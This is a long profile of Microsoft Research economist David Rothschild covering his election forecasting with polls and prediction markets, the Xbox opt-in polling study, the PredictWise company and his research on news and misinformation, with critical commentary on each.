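# David Rothschild, economist at Microsoft Research: career, collaborators and research

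## From Wharton to Microsoft Research New York, 2006 to 2012

David M. Rothschild is an economist at Microsoft Research in New York City. He began with election forecasting and went on to study public opinion, news and, most recently, markets in which AI agents trade. He has worked at the New York laboratory since it opened in 2012. He gives his title as Senior Principal Researcher in his *CV* and as Senior Principal Research Manager on his home page.

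Rothschild worked in politics before he became an economist. He earned degrees in civil engineering and history from Brown University in 2002, and spent a summer as a White House intern while he was a student. He was materials director for Tony Sanchez's 2002 campaign for governor of Texas, then president of DemStore, a Washington firm that designed, produced and sold campaign goods, from 2003 to 2006. Rothschild describes DemStore as the largest firm of its kind in the country and says that it handled merchandise for all the major Democratic presidential campaigns of 2004. A Kerry–Edwards campaign button in the Button Museum has DemStore's web address on its edge, which is outside evidence of the firm's trade, though not of its ranking.

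In 2006 he started a PhD in applied economics at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, and he finished it in 2011. He names as his advisers the economist Justin Wolfers, who had already published on prediction markets, and the political scientist Sunshine Hillygus. Rothschild also thanked Hillygus as editor in his first article on prediction markets, which appeared in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2009.

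### How polls and markets yield a probability

To estimate a candidate's chance of winning from a poll showing 52 percent support, a forecaster has to know how far such figures tend to move before Election Day and how wrong they usually are. In *Forecasting Elections*, Rothschild (2009) makes this estimate in three steps.

He first estimates what the two-party vote would be if the election took place that day, using a trend line through all the polls so far. He then projects the final result from that estimate, correcting for two known biases. Early leads shrink, and the party in office does better on election day than in its late-summer polls. Rothschild cites figures from the political scientist James Campbell for 1952 to 1996, in which September leads shrank by nearly half and a candidate of the incumbent party who polled 47 percent could expect 50 percent of the vote. Rothschild regresses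 past results on past polls, V = α + βP, using α to offset the bias against incumbents and β to shrink the leads, and estimates both separately for each day before the election.

The last step treats the final vote as a bell curve around the projection and calculates how much of the curve lies above 50 percent. A candidate with a projected 52 percent and a standard deviation of four points has about a 69 percent chance of winning. If the standard deviation is only two points, as it might be shortly before the election, the chance rises to 84 percent.

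In a prediction market, the probability comes from trading. Suppose a contract pays $10 if the Democrat wins and nothing otherwise. Someone who buys it for $6 will gain $4 or lose $6, so buying makes sense only if they think the Democrat has at least a 60 percent chance. Traders who think the chance is higher than the price implies buy and push the price up, while those who think it is lower sell and push it down. The price at which they balance serves as a rough probability. The Iowa Electronic Market, which began the modern era of prediction markets in 1988, introduced this type of contract in 1992.

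In *Forecasting*, a set of slides from December 2011, Rothschild (2011) listed four differences between polls and markets. Pollsters draw a random sample, while traders select themselves. A poll asks what respondents intend to do, while a trade expresses what the trader expects to happen. Pollsters average the answers, but a market weights them by the money staked, as a proxy for confidence. Traders, unlike poll respondents, can lose money by misstating their beliefs.

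Market prices have a bias of their own, the favourite-longshot bias: they overrate unlikely outcomes and underrate likely ones. Rothschild's illustration is a trader who, sixty days before the vote, thinks the Democrat has a 95 percent chance. The trader cannot use the stake for anything else until the election, and pays a transaction cost of 1.5 cents on the dollar as well, so will bid only about 85 cents for a contract that pays a dollar. Some bettors also simply prefer a longshot to a safe bet of equal expected value. Rothschild corrects the price with a formula from Wolfers, Andrew Leigh and Eric Zitzewitz:

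probability = Φ(1.64 × Φ⁻¹(price))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a distance from the middle of the bell curve, in standard deviations, into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. For a price of 80 cents, Φ⁻¹(0.80) is 0.84. Multiplying by 1.64 gives 1.38, and Φ(1.38) is about 0.92. The same calculation lowers a 20-cent longshot to 8 percent, leaves a 50-cent contract at 50 percent, and raises the cautious trader's 85 cents to 96 percent, close to what the trader believed. The three economists had estimated the 1.64 from presidential betting markets between 1880 and 2004, without using the 2008 results.

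### Markets against polls in 2008

Rothschild's 2009 article was a reply to Erikson and Wlezien (2008). In *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?*, they had objected to the common practice of comparing market prices with raw polls, because a price forecasts the Election Day result while a poll records preferences on the day of the interview. They corrected the polls for known biases and concluded that the corrected polls predicted the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 better than the Iowa market did. Rothschild accepted their point about polls but objected that they had left the market's bias in place, treating it as a defect of markets when a formula could remove it.

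He compared forecasts for 74 races, 50 state-level presidential contests and 24 Senate races, over the last 130 days of the 2008 campaign. He used raw and corrected prices from the online exchange Intrade, his own corrected poll forecast, and the probabilities published by FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecasting website. The forecasts nearly always favoured the same candidate. Intrade and his poll forecast disagreed in 473 of 8,361 daily observations, and Intrade was right in two-thirds of those. Counting correct winners would therefore have shown little difference between the forecasts, so he scored each one by its squared error, (1 − p)², where p is the probability it gave the eventual winner. A forecast that gave the winner 90 percent has a squared error of 0.01, and one that gave 60 percent has a squared error of 0.16.

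Intrade was slightly less accurate on average than FiveThirtyEight before the correction and more accurate after it, by a margin that depended on the date. In the presidential races, the corrected market had a significantly smaller error than either FiveThirtyEight or Rothschild's simpler poll forecast until mid-September. Around then, the market and FiveThirtyEight both overreacted to John McCain's bounce after the Republican convention, and the simpler forecast was more accurate for a while. In the last weeks, the market was slightly more accurate than FiveThirtyEight and much more accurate than the simpler forecast. There was no significant difference in the Senate races.

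Rothschild also estimated the weight each source would get in a combined forecast. Before Labor Day, the corrected market had a coefficient of 1.41, while his poll forecast had one of 0.27, which was too small to distinguish from zero. His explanation is that traders can read the polls and add information that polls miss or pick up late, such as a scandal that only a few people know about yet.

This is good evidence about 2008 but weaker evidence about elections in general. The 74 races moved together, and Rothschild treats his own standard errors as a lower bound. He had only 14 saved rounds of FiveThirtyEight's presidential forecasts, most from late in the campaign. The formula was also unstable. The best multiplier for 2008 was 2.72, not 1.64, and it would have turned an 80-cent price into a 99 percent chance. Favourites seldom lost that year, so any rule that pushed forecasts closer to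 0 or 100 percent would have looked good.

Other researchers continued the argument. Erikson and Wlezien (2012) compared betting markets before and after the arrival of opinion polls, and found that prices predicted far better before polls existed. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2014) studied a large number of American elections and favored the markets.

### Asking voters who will win

One of the four contrasts in the slides is that traders bet on who will win, not on whom they like. If that is why markets do well, a pollster could run a cheaper experiment by asking ordinary voters who they think will win. Rothschild and his adviser, Wolfers, tried this in *Forecasting Elections* (2011), which was first posted that July and has the same main title as the 2009 article.

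The fuller draft by Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) uses the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey that asked people both whom they would vote for and who they thought would carry their state. The data cover 13,208 respondents in 345 state-level presidential races, from ten elections between 1952 and 2008. The majority's expectation picked the winner in 279 races, and the majority's voting intention did so in 239. Differences between samples cannot explain this difference, because the same people answered both questions.

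The two questions gave the same forecast in most states. Where they differed, the expectation question was right about three times in four. The paper's introduction says it was right in 60 of 77 disagreements, while the main text gives 76.3 percent of 76, or 58. The second count fits the totals better, because it leaves 18 disagreements in which the other question was right, and 58 minus 18 equals the 40-race gap between the questions.

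The survey averaged only 38 respondents per state, however. A sample that small is a poor guide to how a state will vote, so an expectation question should help most there. Rothschild and Wolfers therefore also collected whatever polls they could find from several countries that had asked both questions. These polls typically had about 1,000 respondents.

| Polls | Expectation question picked the winner | Intention question picked the winner |
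|---|---|---|
| 345 state races, 1952–2008 | 80.9% | 69.3% |
| Archive polls, up to 90 days before the election | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| Archive polls, 91 to 180 days before | 73.6% | 56.0% |
| Archive polls, more than 180 days before | 47.8% | 62.9% |

The expectation question's advantage holds in larger polls, but not everywhere. In American polls from the last 90 days before the election, it is less than four points, 84.9 percent against 81.3. More than six months before the election, the intention question did better, and the two economists say they are not sure why. In a test on the 2008 state races, which they had not used to fit their model, expectations predicted vote shares with a smaller error, but the difference could be due to chance.

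Rothschild and Wolfers argue that asking people who they expect to win works because people know something about how others will vote. In their model, each respondent perceives the true vote share with some error and names whichever candidate appears to be above half. The data imply that this error has a standard deviation of 15 points. That is also the sampling error of a random poll of 11 people, so each answer carries as much information as if the respondent had polled herself and ten others. Friends tend to vote alike, so a circle of friends is less informative than a random sample. When Rothschild and Wolfers allowed for this, using a survey that asked people how their acquaintances had voted, the number of people rose from 11 to about 20. The model also converts expectations into vote shares. If two-thirds of respondents in a state expect the Democrat to win, the implied Democratic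 share is about 56.5 percent.

Rothschild and Wolfers tested whether respondents were merely repeating published polls. If they were, a thousand respondents would provide no more information than one, and the estimate that each drew on a circle of twenty friends would be wrong. They reasoned that everyone in a state would then give the same answer. They simulated elections with different mixtures of shared and private information and compared the results with the survey. Real respondents disagreed a great deal, most of all in close races, as they would if each had private information. A statistical model that separated variation shared by everyone in a race from variation between individuals attributed very little to the shared part, and the estimated circle of friends hardly changed.

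That answers the simplest version of the objection, but it is less effective against a version in which people half remember a poll or see only the polls that their preferred news source reports, because those people would also disagree with one another. Wolfers himself said, in an interview summarised by the University of Michigan's Ford School, that respondents draw on news coverage and campaign performance as well as their social networks. Wishful thinking may also play a part. About 71 percent of respondents expected their own candidate to win the state, and the model, in which people reasonably count themselves among the voters they know, accounts for only about half the gap in expectations between the two parties' supporters.

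In a further test that mattered for Rothschild's next work, he and Wolfers kept only the people in each sample who intended to vote Democratic, or only those who intended to vote Republican. After they corrected for each group's known lean, the expectations of one party's supporters still forecast the vote better than the intentions of the full sample. The root mean squared error was 7.0 points against 7.5 for the Democrats, and 6.2 against 7.1 for the Republicans. A badly skewed sample could therefore yield a usable forecast if the forecaster knew which way it leaned.

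### From Yahoo! to Microsoft

Rothschild left Wharton in 2011 for a postdoctoral post at Yahoo! Research in New York, where his projects included The Signal, a Yahoo! site about prediction. The job lasted about a year. *Microsoft Hires Yahoo! Researchers for New NYC Lab* (Daily Research News, 2012) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of Yahoo!'s research unit, left for Google in March 2012. In April Yahoo! announced 2,000 job cuts, about 14 percent of its workforce. The cuts included research staff.

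Raghavan had personally recruited much of the group. In a post for Communications of the ACM, John Langford, a machine learning researcher in the New York office, wrote that he saw Raghavan's departure and the new chief executive's apparent lack of interest as the end of the experiment. People who already had offers accepted them, and everyone else began looking for jobs. The New York group approached many companies. Langford wrote that only Microsoft moved fast enough, and had broad enough interests and the right technical culture, to make offers that he and much of the office could not resist.

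Jennifer Chayes, who ran Microsoft's research lab in New England, told Xconomy, in *Microsoft Adds NYC Research Site Targeting Social Science Questions*, that when she heard of possible trouble at Yahoo! she e-mailed David Pennock, a prediction markets specialist and former Microsoft intern, to ask if he was all right. She admitted that this was partly opportunistic, because he had been on her list of people to hire for years. Pennock told The New York Times, in *Microsoft Taps Yahoo Scientists for New York Research Lab*, that he was attracted by the freedom to do research and the chance for it to have a practical effect. The newspaper also pointed to the data that Microsoft held from Bing, Skype and Xbox Live.

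The lab opened on May 3, 2012 with 15 researchers, of whom 14 came from Yahoo! according to All Things D, in *Microsoft Hires 14 Yahoo Researchers to Kick-Start New NYC Research Lab*, and 13 according to the blog Computational Complexity (2012). Rothschild was among the first eight Microsoft named, and Knies, in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*, introduced him as an expert in economics and prediction markets. The other seven were Pennock, Langford, Dan Goldstein, Siddharth Suri, Jake Hofman, Sharad Goel and Duncan Watts. Rothschild later worked with Goel on polling and with Watts, a sociologist, on news and misinformation.

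## PredictWise and polling with Goel and Gelman, 2010 to 2020

PredictWise was a website where Rothschild published running probabilities for elections, awards shows and sporting events. He says it ran from 2010, when he was still at Wharton, to 2020. In 2012 he also posted on The Signal, and Microsoft's *’12 Campaign* describes pundits flocking to both blogs.

### How the forecasts worked

In *Combining forecasts for elections*, Rothschild (2015) explains the model behind his 2012 forecasts, which ran on a public website. He does not name the site, but the model's components match those he listed in a HuffPost column that also appeared on PredictWise.

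The model had three inputs. The first was fundamentals, which are facts available months ahead, such as past results, presidential approval, incumbency and income growth in each state. Rothschild had built this part with his Yahoo! colleague Patrick Hummel. The second was an average of state polls, which he turned into a probability much as he had in 2009. This time he also corrected for his finding that large leads shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. The third was the market price, taken as the midpoint between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices on Intrade and averaged with the price on the betting exchange Betfair where both were available. He corrected it for favourite-longshot bias with the same formula as before, keeping the multiplier of 1.64 because races from 2004 to 2010 gave almost the same figure, 1.67.

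Each input gave a probability for each state. To combine them, Rothschild converted each one into a distance along the bell curve, took a weighted average and converted the result back:

P = Φ(w₁Φ⁻¹(fundamentals) + w₂Φ⁻¹(polls) + w₃Φ⁻¹(market))

Rothschild gave fundamentals, polls and markets a third of the weight each at 130 days before the election. The weights then changed linearly until Election Day, when fundamentals had zero weight and polls and markets had half each. If the fundamentals gave a candidate 60 percent, the polls 80 and the market 70, the combined forecast would be about 70 percent at the start of the period and 75 percent at the end. Rothschild deliberately rounded the weights because he had only 202 races from four election years and did not trust them to support more precise values.

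The site published probabilities for every state in the presidential race and for each Senate race, and updated them every few minutes. By Rothschild's count, it had well over a million page views between October 1 and Election Day. He had set the model beforehand, so 2012 was a fair test. Polls were more accurate than markets for about a month early on, and markets were more accurate for about 45 days from late summer. The combined forecast stayed close to whichever source was doing better, though it was not always the most accurate. However, the 83 races were correlated, as those of 2008 had been.

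### Hits, misses and the 2016 election

His best-known success was a forecast based on fundamentals alone. In February 2012, before the Republicans had a nominee, Hummel and Rothschild forecast that Barack Obama would win 303 electoral votes to 235. They picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, counting Washington, D.C., and missed only Florida, which Obama narrowly won. Most states vote much as they did four years earlier, so predicting vote shares is a harder test than picking winners. Hummel told Communications of the ACM that their median error was 1.6 points, and that only one of 23 polling organisations had a smaller average error with forecasts made the day before the election. That comparison favours their forecast a little, because a median, unlike an average, is insensitive to the size of the worst misses.

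Rothschild forecast the Oscars from markets and the predictions of his site's users, because nobody polls the Academy's members and a film's budget or takings cannot explain why it wins one award and loses another. He picked 19 of 24 winners in 2013, 21 in 2014 and 20 in 2015, according to Engadget's *Microsoft came remarkably close to predicting all 24 Oscar winners* (2015). He called the 2015 result "perfectly calibrated". A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80 percent chance happen 80 percent of the time, so a calibrated forecaster whose 24 favourites have an average chance of 83 percent should expect about four of them to lose.

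Rothschild's most famous miss was the 2016 presidential election. He collected bookmakers' odds, an aggregate of the polls and prices from three prediction markets, and in mid-May he gave the Democrat a 72 percent chance in Columbia Magazine's *Political Futures*. On election night he gave Hillary Clinton about 89 percent, in a clip that PBS later broadcast in *How prediction market prophets bet on the wrong president*. Boise State University lists PredictWise's final figure as 86 percent. Rothschild also had a fundamentals model that gave the Republican 282 electoral votes, enough to win. He told PBS that he would not claim to have been right, because he had looked at the campaign news, like everyone else, and decided that the fundamentals would be off that year. He had put the market figure at the top of the site because markets had the best historical record.

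An event with an 11 percent chance happens about one time in nine, so Donald Trump's victory does not show that an 89 percent chance of his losing was wrong. Only a long run of forecasts could show that. But a single result can be evidence for one forecaster over another. According to Boise State's list, PredictWise gave Trump a 14 percent chance, FiveThirtyEight 35 percent and the Princeton Election Consortium 1 percent. His win favours FiveThirtyEight over PredictWise by 2.5 to 1, and PredictWise over Princeton by 14 to 1. Someone who trusted PredictWise three times as much as FiveThirtyEight before the election should still have trusted it slightly more afterwards.

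Pavel Atanasov and Regina Joseph scored several of the forecasts by squared error in Good Authority's *Which election forecast was the most accurate?* (2016). On the final day, the crowd forecasts from Good Judgment and Hypermind scored 0.56 and 0.61, and PredictWise was less accurate than both. Atanasov and Joseph had worked on Good Judgment's predecessor until 2015. They attributed the poll-based models' errors mainly to overconfidence rather than bias towards Democrats, because one of the most confident models did best in Arizona and Iowa, which Trump won.

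Dan Goldstein, Rothschild's colleague in New York, had written that calibrated markets must sometimes be wrong. *Election surprise, and Three ways of thinking about probability* (2016), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, accepts this but argues that forecasters should still examine a miss as investigators examine a plane crash. The favourite-longshot correction would be one thing to examine at PredictWise. Traders on PredictIt gave Clinton about an 80 percent chance on election night. If Rothschild was still using the 1.64 formula, a price of only 77 cents would have produced his 89 percent.

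### The Xbox polls

While PredictWise was combining other people's polls, Rothschild was also looking for a cheaper way to conduct polls. The share of people who answered telephone polls had fallen from 36 percent in 1997 to 9 percent in 2012. For the last 45 days of the 2012 campaign, he and three colleagues ran a short daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox game console, open to any user. The colleagues were Sharad Goel, then at Microsoft, Andrew Gelman, a statistician and political scientist at Columbia University, and Wei Wang, who also worked at Columbia. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* reports 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people.

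Men made up 93 percent of respondents but 47 percent of voters, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of respondents but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. The magazine *Literary Digest* had made the same kind of mistake in 1936 with more than two million postal replies, and its failure had driven non-representative polls out of favour.

Wang and colleagues corrected the answers with multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP). They divided voters into cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, estimated Obama's support in each cell, and then weighted the cells by their share of the electorate:

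estimate = Σ Nⱼŷⱼ / Σ Nⱼ

Here ŷⱼ is the estimated support in cell j and Nⱼ is the number of voters in that cell. In an invented panel that is 90 percent male, 45 percent of the men and 55 percent of the women support a candidate. The raw result is 0.9 × 45 + 0.1 × 55 = 46 percent. If men are 47 percent of voters, the reweighted result is 0.47 × 45 + 0.53 × 55 = 50.3 percent, so the candidate goes from losing to winning.

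The Xbox study had 176,256 cells and an average of about two respondents per cell. Many cells must have been empty, so the team could not simply average the answers in each, as a pollster with two cells can. The regression instead estimates an effect for each characteristic, and pulls effects based on few people towards the average. The estimate for older Democratic women in Wyoming therefore draws on answers from older people, Democrats, women and Wyoming residents throughout the panel. The team took the weights from the 2008 exit poll, so the method used only information available to pollsters during the campaign.

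The day before the election, the adjusted estimate of Obama's share was 0.6 points off the result. The average error across the 51 state-level contests was 2.5 points. Among women aged 65 and over, perhaps the hardest group to reach through a game console, the estimate for Obama was 49.5 percent, compared with 48.5 percent in the 2012 exit poll. After a further correction for the usual drift between polls and results, Obama's estimated chance of winning was 88 percent.

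The correction of such a skewed sample was impressive, but it covered only one election, and the team had unusually good information, since party and past vote predict the next vote very well. MRP also assumes that the people who answer resemble those in the same cell who do not. Suppose that in the invented example, 50 percent of the women on the panel supported the candidate, compared with 55 percent of women in general. Reweighting would then give 47.7 percent, and interviewing more women of the same sort would not correct the error.

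### Swings in who answers

Because many Xbox users answered repeatedly, the team could also study whether voters changed their minds. Obama's lead in the polls vanished after the first presidential debate on October 3, 2012, which most observers thought he had lost. In Pew Research surveys, his support fell from 51 percent in mid-September to 46 percent just after the debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) noted in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that, oddly, the share of respondents who said they had voted for him in 2008 also fell, from 47 to 42 percent.

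Either the debate had changed how people remembered their last vote, or different people were answering. Pew could not tell which, because it interviewed a new sample each time. The Xbox panel made it possible to check, since users had stated their party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first joined. Gelman and colleagues studied the 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. When they adjusted each day's answers for demographics alone, they found the same collapse in Obama's support as the media polls. When they also adjusted for the political characteristics, most of the collapse disappeared, because Democrats had been less willing to take the survey for two weeks after the debate.

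Pollsters usually avoid weighting by party because someone who changes candidate may change party too, so the weighting could hide a real swing. Weighting by the party people gave at the start avoids this problem. The finding is about net movement, since some people did switch candidates, but switches in opposite directions largely cancelled out. Gelman and colleagues also used the RAND American Life Panel, which has a high response rate, and concluded that the real swings in 2012 were quite small.

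This complicates one of Rothschild's arguments for markets. In his paper on combining forecasts, he cited as an advantage that the forecast moved during the first debate, days before new polls arrived. If the later movement in the polls was mostly a change in who answered, the traders who sold Obama contracts that night may have correctly predicted the next week's polls but overestimated how many voters had changed their minds.

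### The real margin of error

A poll's stated margin of error covers only chance differences between a random sample and the population. It leaves out errors caused by people refusing to answer, wrong guesses about who will vote, and late changes of mind. In *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*, Houshmand Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman measured the total error by comparing 4,221 late-campaign polls with the results of 608 state-level races for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014.

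The typical error was about 3.5 points, roughly twice what the stated margins implied. A poll of 800 people normally has a margin of plus or minus 3.5 points, which should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. With errors this large, the margin would have to be about seven points. Gelman (2021), in *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting*, makes a weaker claim, that nonsampling errors are on average about as large as sampling error. If the two were independent, the total error would be about 1.4 times the sampling error, not twice.

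Averaging many polls does not solve this, because polls of the same race tend to miss in the same direction. Shirani-Mehr and his co-authors found a shared error of about two points in the average race. A forecaster who treats ten polls as ten independent measurements will be much too sure of the result.

### Tobias Konitzer and the PredictWise company

In 2016 Rothschild tried opt-in polling again with Tobias Konitzer and Sam Corbett-Davies, both at Stanford. They used Pollfish, a company that places surveys inside mobile apps, and collected 26,000 responses over 11 months. The sample was far smaller than the Xbox panel, so they assumed that a group's preferences seldom change much in a week and built a model that carried information over from one wave to the next. They also replaced the old exit poll with an estimate of who would vote, based on census data and a commercial file of 146 million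 registered voters.

In *Non-Representative Surveys*, Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017) used a cheap opt-in poll to estimate Clinton's share of the two-party vote at 50.56 percent. She got 51.11. They describe the miss as less than half a point, though it was 0.55. Their typical state error was 4.24 points, slightly worse than the 3.62 for HuffPost Pollster's average of many conventional polls. In the 15 closest states, the errors were 2.89 and 2.57. But their poll correctly had Pennsylvania, Florida and North Carolina, which decided the election, leaning to Trump, while The New York Times's model had Clinton ahead in all three.

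Two details weaken the result. The team added an interaction term between race and education to the model after the election. They say they released results during the campaign, but the blog post they cite for their original predictions is dated three days after the vote.

PredictWise, previously a website that forecast elections, became a company in October 2017, according to Gust's *PredictWise*, which lists three employees and a subscription dashboard of opinion data for advertisers and campaigns. Konitzer was chief executive and Rothschild co-founder. Konitzer had left a job at Facebook to work against Trump, according to Higher Ground Labs' *Company Profile*, and the firm sold its data to progressive campaigns. It claimed to track all Americans on more than 250 political, economic and psychological dimensions. In *20-For-20*, the company proposed a "permanent campaign" of progressive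 messages guided by continuous surveys.

Rothschild says in his CV that he led the development of the firm's "market intelligence platform", which "scaled to millions of users". He does not say who the users were. Higher Ground Labs mentions data from "millions of cellphones", but those were sources of data, not customers. The end date is also uncertain. The CV gives 2020, while The Org's *Tobias Konitzer, PhD* lists Konitzer at the firm until 2021. Konitzer then ran a firm that predicts how much customers will spend.

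### Random samples or adjusted panels

The case for random samples is that they work even if the pollster doesn't know which characteristics matter. If everyone has the same chance of selection, and those selected answer, the sample will resemble the population in every respect, including ones nobody thought to measure, and the pollster can calculate the likely size of the error. An adjusted opt-in poll corrects only for the characteristics in the model. It also has no margin of error in the usual sense, because nobody knows how likely each person was to take part. Once the results were known, Konitzer and colleagues had to widen their state estimates by 4.8 points to cover the true result in 95 percent of states.

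Wang and colleagues reply that hardly anyone conducts such a random poll any more. When nine in ten people do not respond, those who do have chosen themselves, much as the Xbox users did, so the pollster has to adjust either sample. This is a good answer for a telephone poll with a 9 percent response rate, but a weaker one for a survey that spends the money to get most of its sample to respond. Neither team proposes abolishing conventional polls, and Konitzer and colleagues would rather pool the individual answers from both kinds of poll.

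In his CV, Rothschild describes his work on such data as foundational and "now industry standard". Gelman agrees that MRP is now standard at YouGov, which polls an opt-in online panel, and at other firms. But Gelman and Thomas Little had described the technique in 1997, before the Xbox study. The Xbox team showed that it could work on a sample as skewed as theirs.

YouGov has since used MRP to successfully predict British parliamentary results by constituency. But in the 2020 American election, polls of all kinds gave Joe Biden about 54 percent of the two-party vote, and he received 52. Even polls that adjusted for party or past vote, as the Xbox study had, were off by about two points on average. Gelman thinks the most likely reasons are unexpected turnout and Trump supporters being less willing to respond than other people with the same characteristics, a difference MRP cannot correct.

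He suggests that the British elections were easier because most constituencies moved by a similar amount from the previous vote. The Brexit referendum cut across parties and had no such baseline, and the polls missed by four points. Wang and colleagues had expected opt-in polling to be most useful outside presidential elections, in local races and specialised surveys that are too expensive to do by telephone. But pollsters cannot adjust a survey on a new policy question to a past vote or check it against an election result.

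## News and misinformation research with Duncan Watts, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Rothschild, who had been polling voters on their opinions, also began studying the news they were getting. He usually did this work with Duncan Watts, a sociologist who had moved from Yahoo! to Microsoft with him and later left for the University of Pennsylvania. After the 2016 election, many journalists blamed Donald Trump's victory partly on fake news, meaning made-up stories that circulated on Facebook and Twitter. Watts and Rothschild (2017) argued in *Don’t blame the election on fake news. Blame it on the media*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, that mainstream coverage had probably mattered more than fake news.

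### Fake news and front pages in 2016

Watts and Rothschild's argument about fake news rested mainly on its small scale. The 20 most popular fake stories on Facebook drew 8.7 million shares, reactions and comments in the last 100 days of the campaign. If each of Facebook's 1.5 billion users took one action a day, that was 0.006 percent of all activity. Posts by Russian agents reached 126 million users, but Facebook users saw 11 trillion posts over the same period. Watts and Rothschild divided the second number by the first to get 87,000 posts for every fake one, although this divides posts by people, and one person could see several Russian posts. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024), which Rothschild and Watts co-wrote, gives the Russian share as 0.004 percent of the news feed, or one post in 25,000. That is still tiny, but more than three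 times the earlier figure.

Watts and Rothschild also cited an estimate by the economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow. If one fake article were as persuasive as one television campaign ad, the fake news in the economists' database would have changed vote shares by hundredths of a percentage point. The effect would have needed to be about 30 times larger to account for Trump's margin in the deciding states.

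They examined The New York Times from September 1 to Election Day to see what mainstream news had offered instead. Two researchers read all 399 front-page articles. A program sorted the website's articles by keywords in the headline and first paragraph, and the researchers then checked the policy articles by hand.

| New York Times articles | Front page | Website |
|---|---|---|
| About the campaign (front page) or naming Clinton or Trump (website) | 150 | 1,433 |
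| Personal matters and scandals | 54 | 291 |
| Policy | 16 | 70 |
| Policy, with details of a candidate's proposals | 10 | 60 |

More than half of the front-page campaign stories were about the horse race and similar matters, and only five compared the two candidates' policies. The keyword method was crude, because "tax" was on the list of Trump scandal words and a story about his tax plan could have counted as a scandal story. But the hand-coded front pages had 3.4 scandal stories for every policy story, close to the website's 4.2, so the keywords cannot explain much of the imbalance.

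The Times ran ten front-page stories about Hillary Clinton's emails in six days. In the article, Watts and Rothschild say this is as many as it ran on all policy issues in 69 days, but that is true only of policy stories with details, and there were 16 policy stories altogether.

These counts show what the Times published, but Watts and Rothschild did not measure how it affected readers or votes. They thought the email story could have tipped the election. The real swings in the 2012 Xbox polls were small, which is a reason to doubt that either kind of news has large effects, though a small effect can decide a close election. Watts and Rothschild also criticised journalists for assuming that Clinton would win. They conceded that many other informed observers had been surprised, and Rothschild, who had given her an 89 percent chance, was one of them.

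### How much fake news people see

*Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (2020) measured the size of the audience, which a count of articles does not show. Allen and Howland wrote it with Rothschild, Watts and Markus Mobius, an economist at Microsoft.

No single source covered television, computers and phones, so the team combined several. A Nielsen panel of about 100,000 people recorded television viewing, and a Comscore panel recorded time spent on websites and apps. A second Nielsen panel recorded the pages people visited on desktop computers. The team used it to estimate how much news people saw in passing, on Facebook or in search results. For example, if a tenth of the links people followed from Facebook led to news sites, a tenth of the time spent on Facebook would count as news. The panels were made up of mostly different people, so the team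 combined averages for demographic groups instead of following individuals across all three media.

From 2016 to 2018, the average American adult spent 460 minutes a day on these media, and about 400 of those minutes were unrelated to news. Television news took up 54 minutes and online news just under ten. The team defined fake news as anything on a broad list of 98 websites, which included hyperpartisan sites such as Breitbart. Fake news made up 0.15 percent of the total, or about 40 seconds a day. Rothschild told Inverse that anyone worried about misinformation should look at untruthfulness in the mainstream media, because that is where the audience is.

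An average of 40 seconds could mean that everyone sees a little fake news or that a few people read it for hours. About 2 percent of the desktop panel consumed more fake news than mainstream news online, and only 0.7 percent did so and spent at least a minute a day on fake news. Allen and colleagues call such people extremely rare, but 0.7 percent of American adults would be well over a million people.

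The list of sites is a more serious problem because a false or misleading story from a generally reliable outlet counts as ordinary news, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.15 percent is therefore the share of time people spent on 98 websites, not on false claims. This weakens any conclusion that Americans seldom encounter falsehoods, but supports the view that researchers should pay more attention to mainstream news.

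A small amount of fake news could also do a lot of harm. Allen and colleagues accept that a minute of fake news may have more influence than a minute of other news, and they leave the question to later research. By their figures, fake news was about 1 percent of all news consumption, so each minute of it would need about a hundred times the influence of a minute of other news for the total influence to be equal.

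### The dispute over harm

Budak and colleagues took up these objections in *Nature* in June 2024. They reviewed existing research and argued that public debate overestimates how much misinformation people see, blames algorithms too much for that exposure, and treats correlations between social media and social problems as proof that social media causes those problems.

Budak and colleagues focus on heavy consumers. In 2016, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 70 percent of exposures to Russian influence accounts. In late 2020, about 6 percent of YouTube users accounted for 80 percent of exposure to extremist channels. They therefore want platforms and researchers to measure what the heaviest consumers see. They also want platforms held responsible for the tools that let extremist publishers reach these users and profit from them.

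Their best evidence on algorithms is an experiment in which Facebook and Instagram users saw a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual ranked one. These users saw less from politically like-minded sources but more from untrustworthy ones, and their political attitudes did not measurably change. On YouTube, only 0.4 percent of recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. Many viewers of these videos subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, which suggests they were looking for such material.

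The evidence on cause is less consistent. Americans who gave up Facebook for an experiment became less polarised on policy but no less hostile to the other party. In a similar experiment in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who gave it up came to think less well of other groups. Such experiments remove a few people from a platform that everyone else still uses, so they cannot show what society would be like without it. Budak and colleagues say that question probably has no answer. This is a good reason to doubt both confident claims of harm and the conclusion that the harm is small.

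*Nature* published a comment the same day calling misinformation a bigger threat to democracy than people might think, because it can increase polarisation and undermine trust in elections. In Undark's October 2024 interview, *Are We Misinformed About Misinformation?*, Rothschild said he did not necessarily think the comment was wrong. He thought the two sides were talking past each other, since his group did not dismiss the harm and wanted to fight it where it was concentrated. Scientific American describes a vigorous debate among researchers over the size of the problem.

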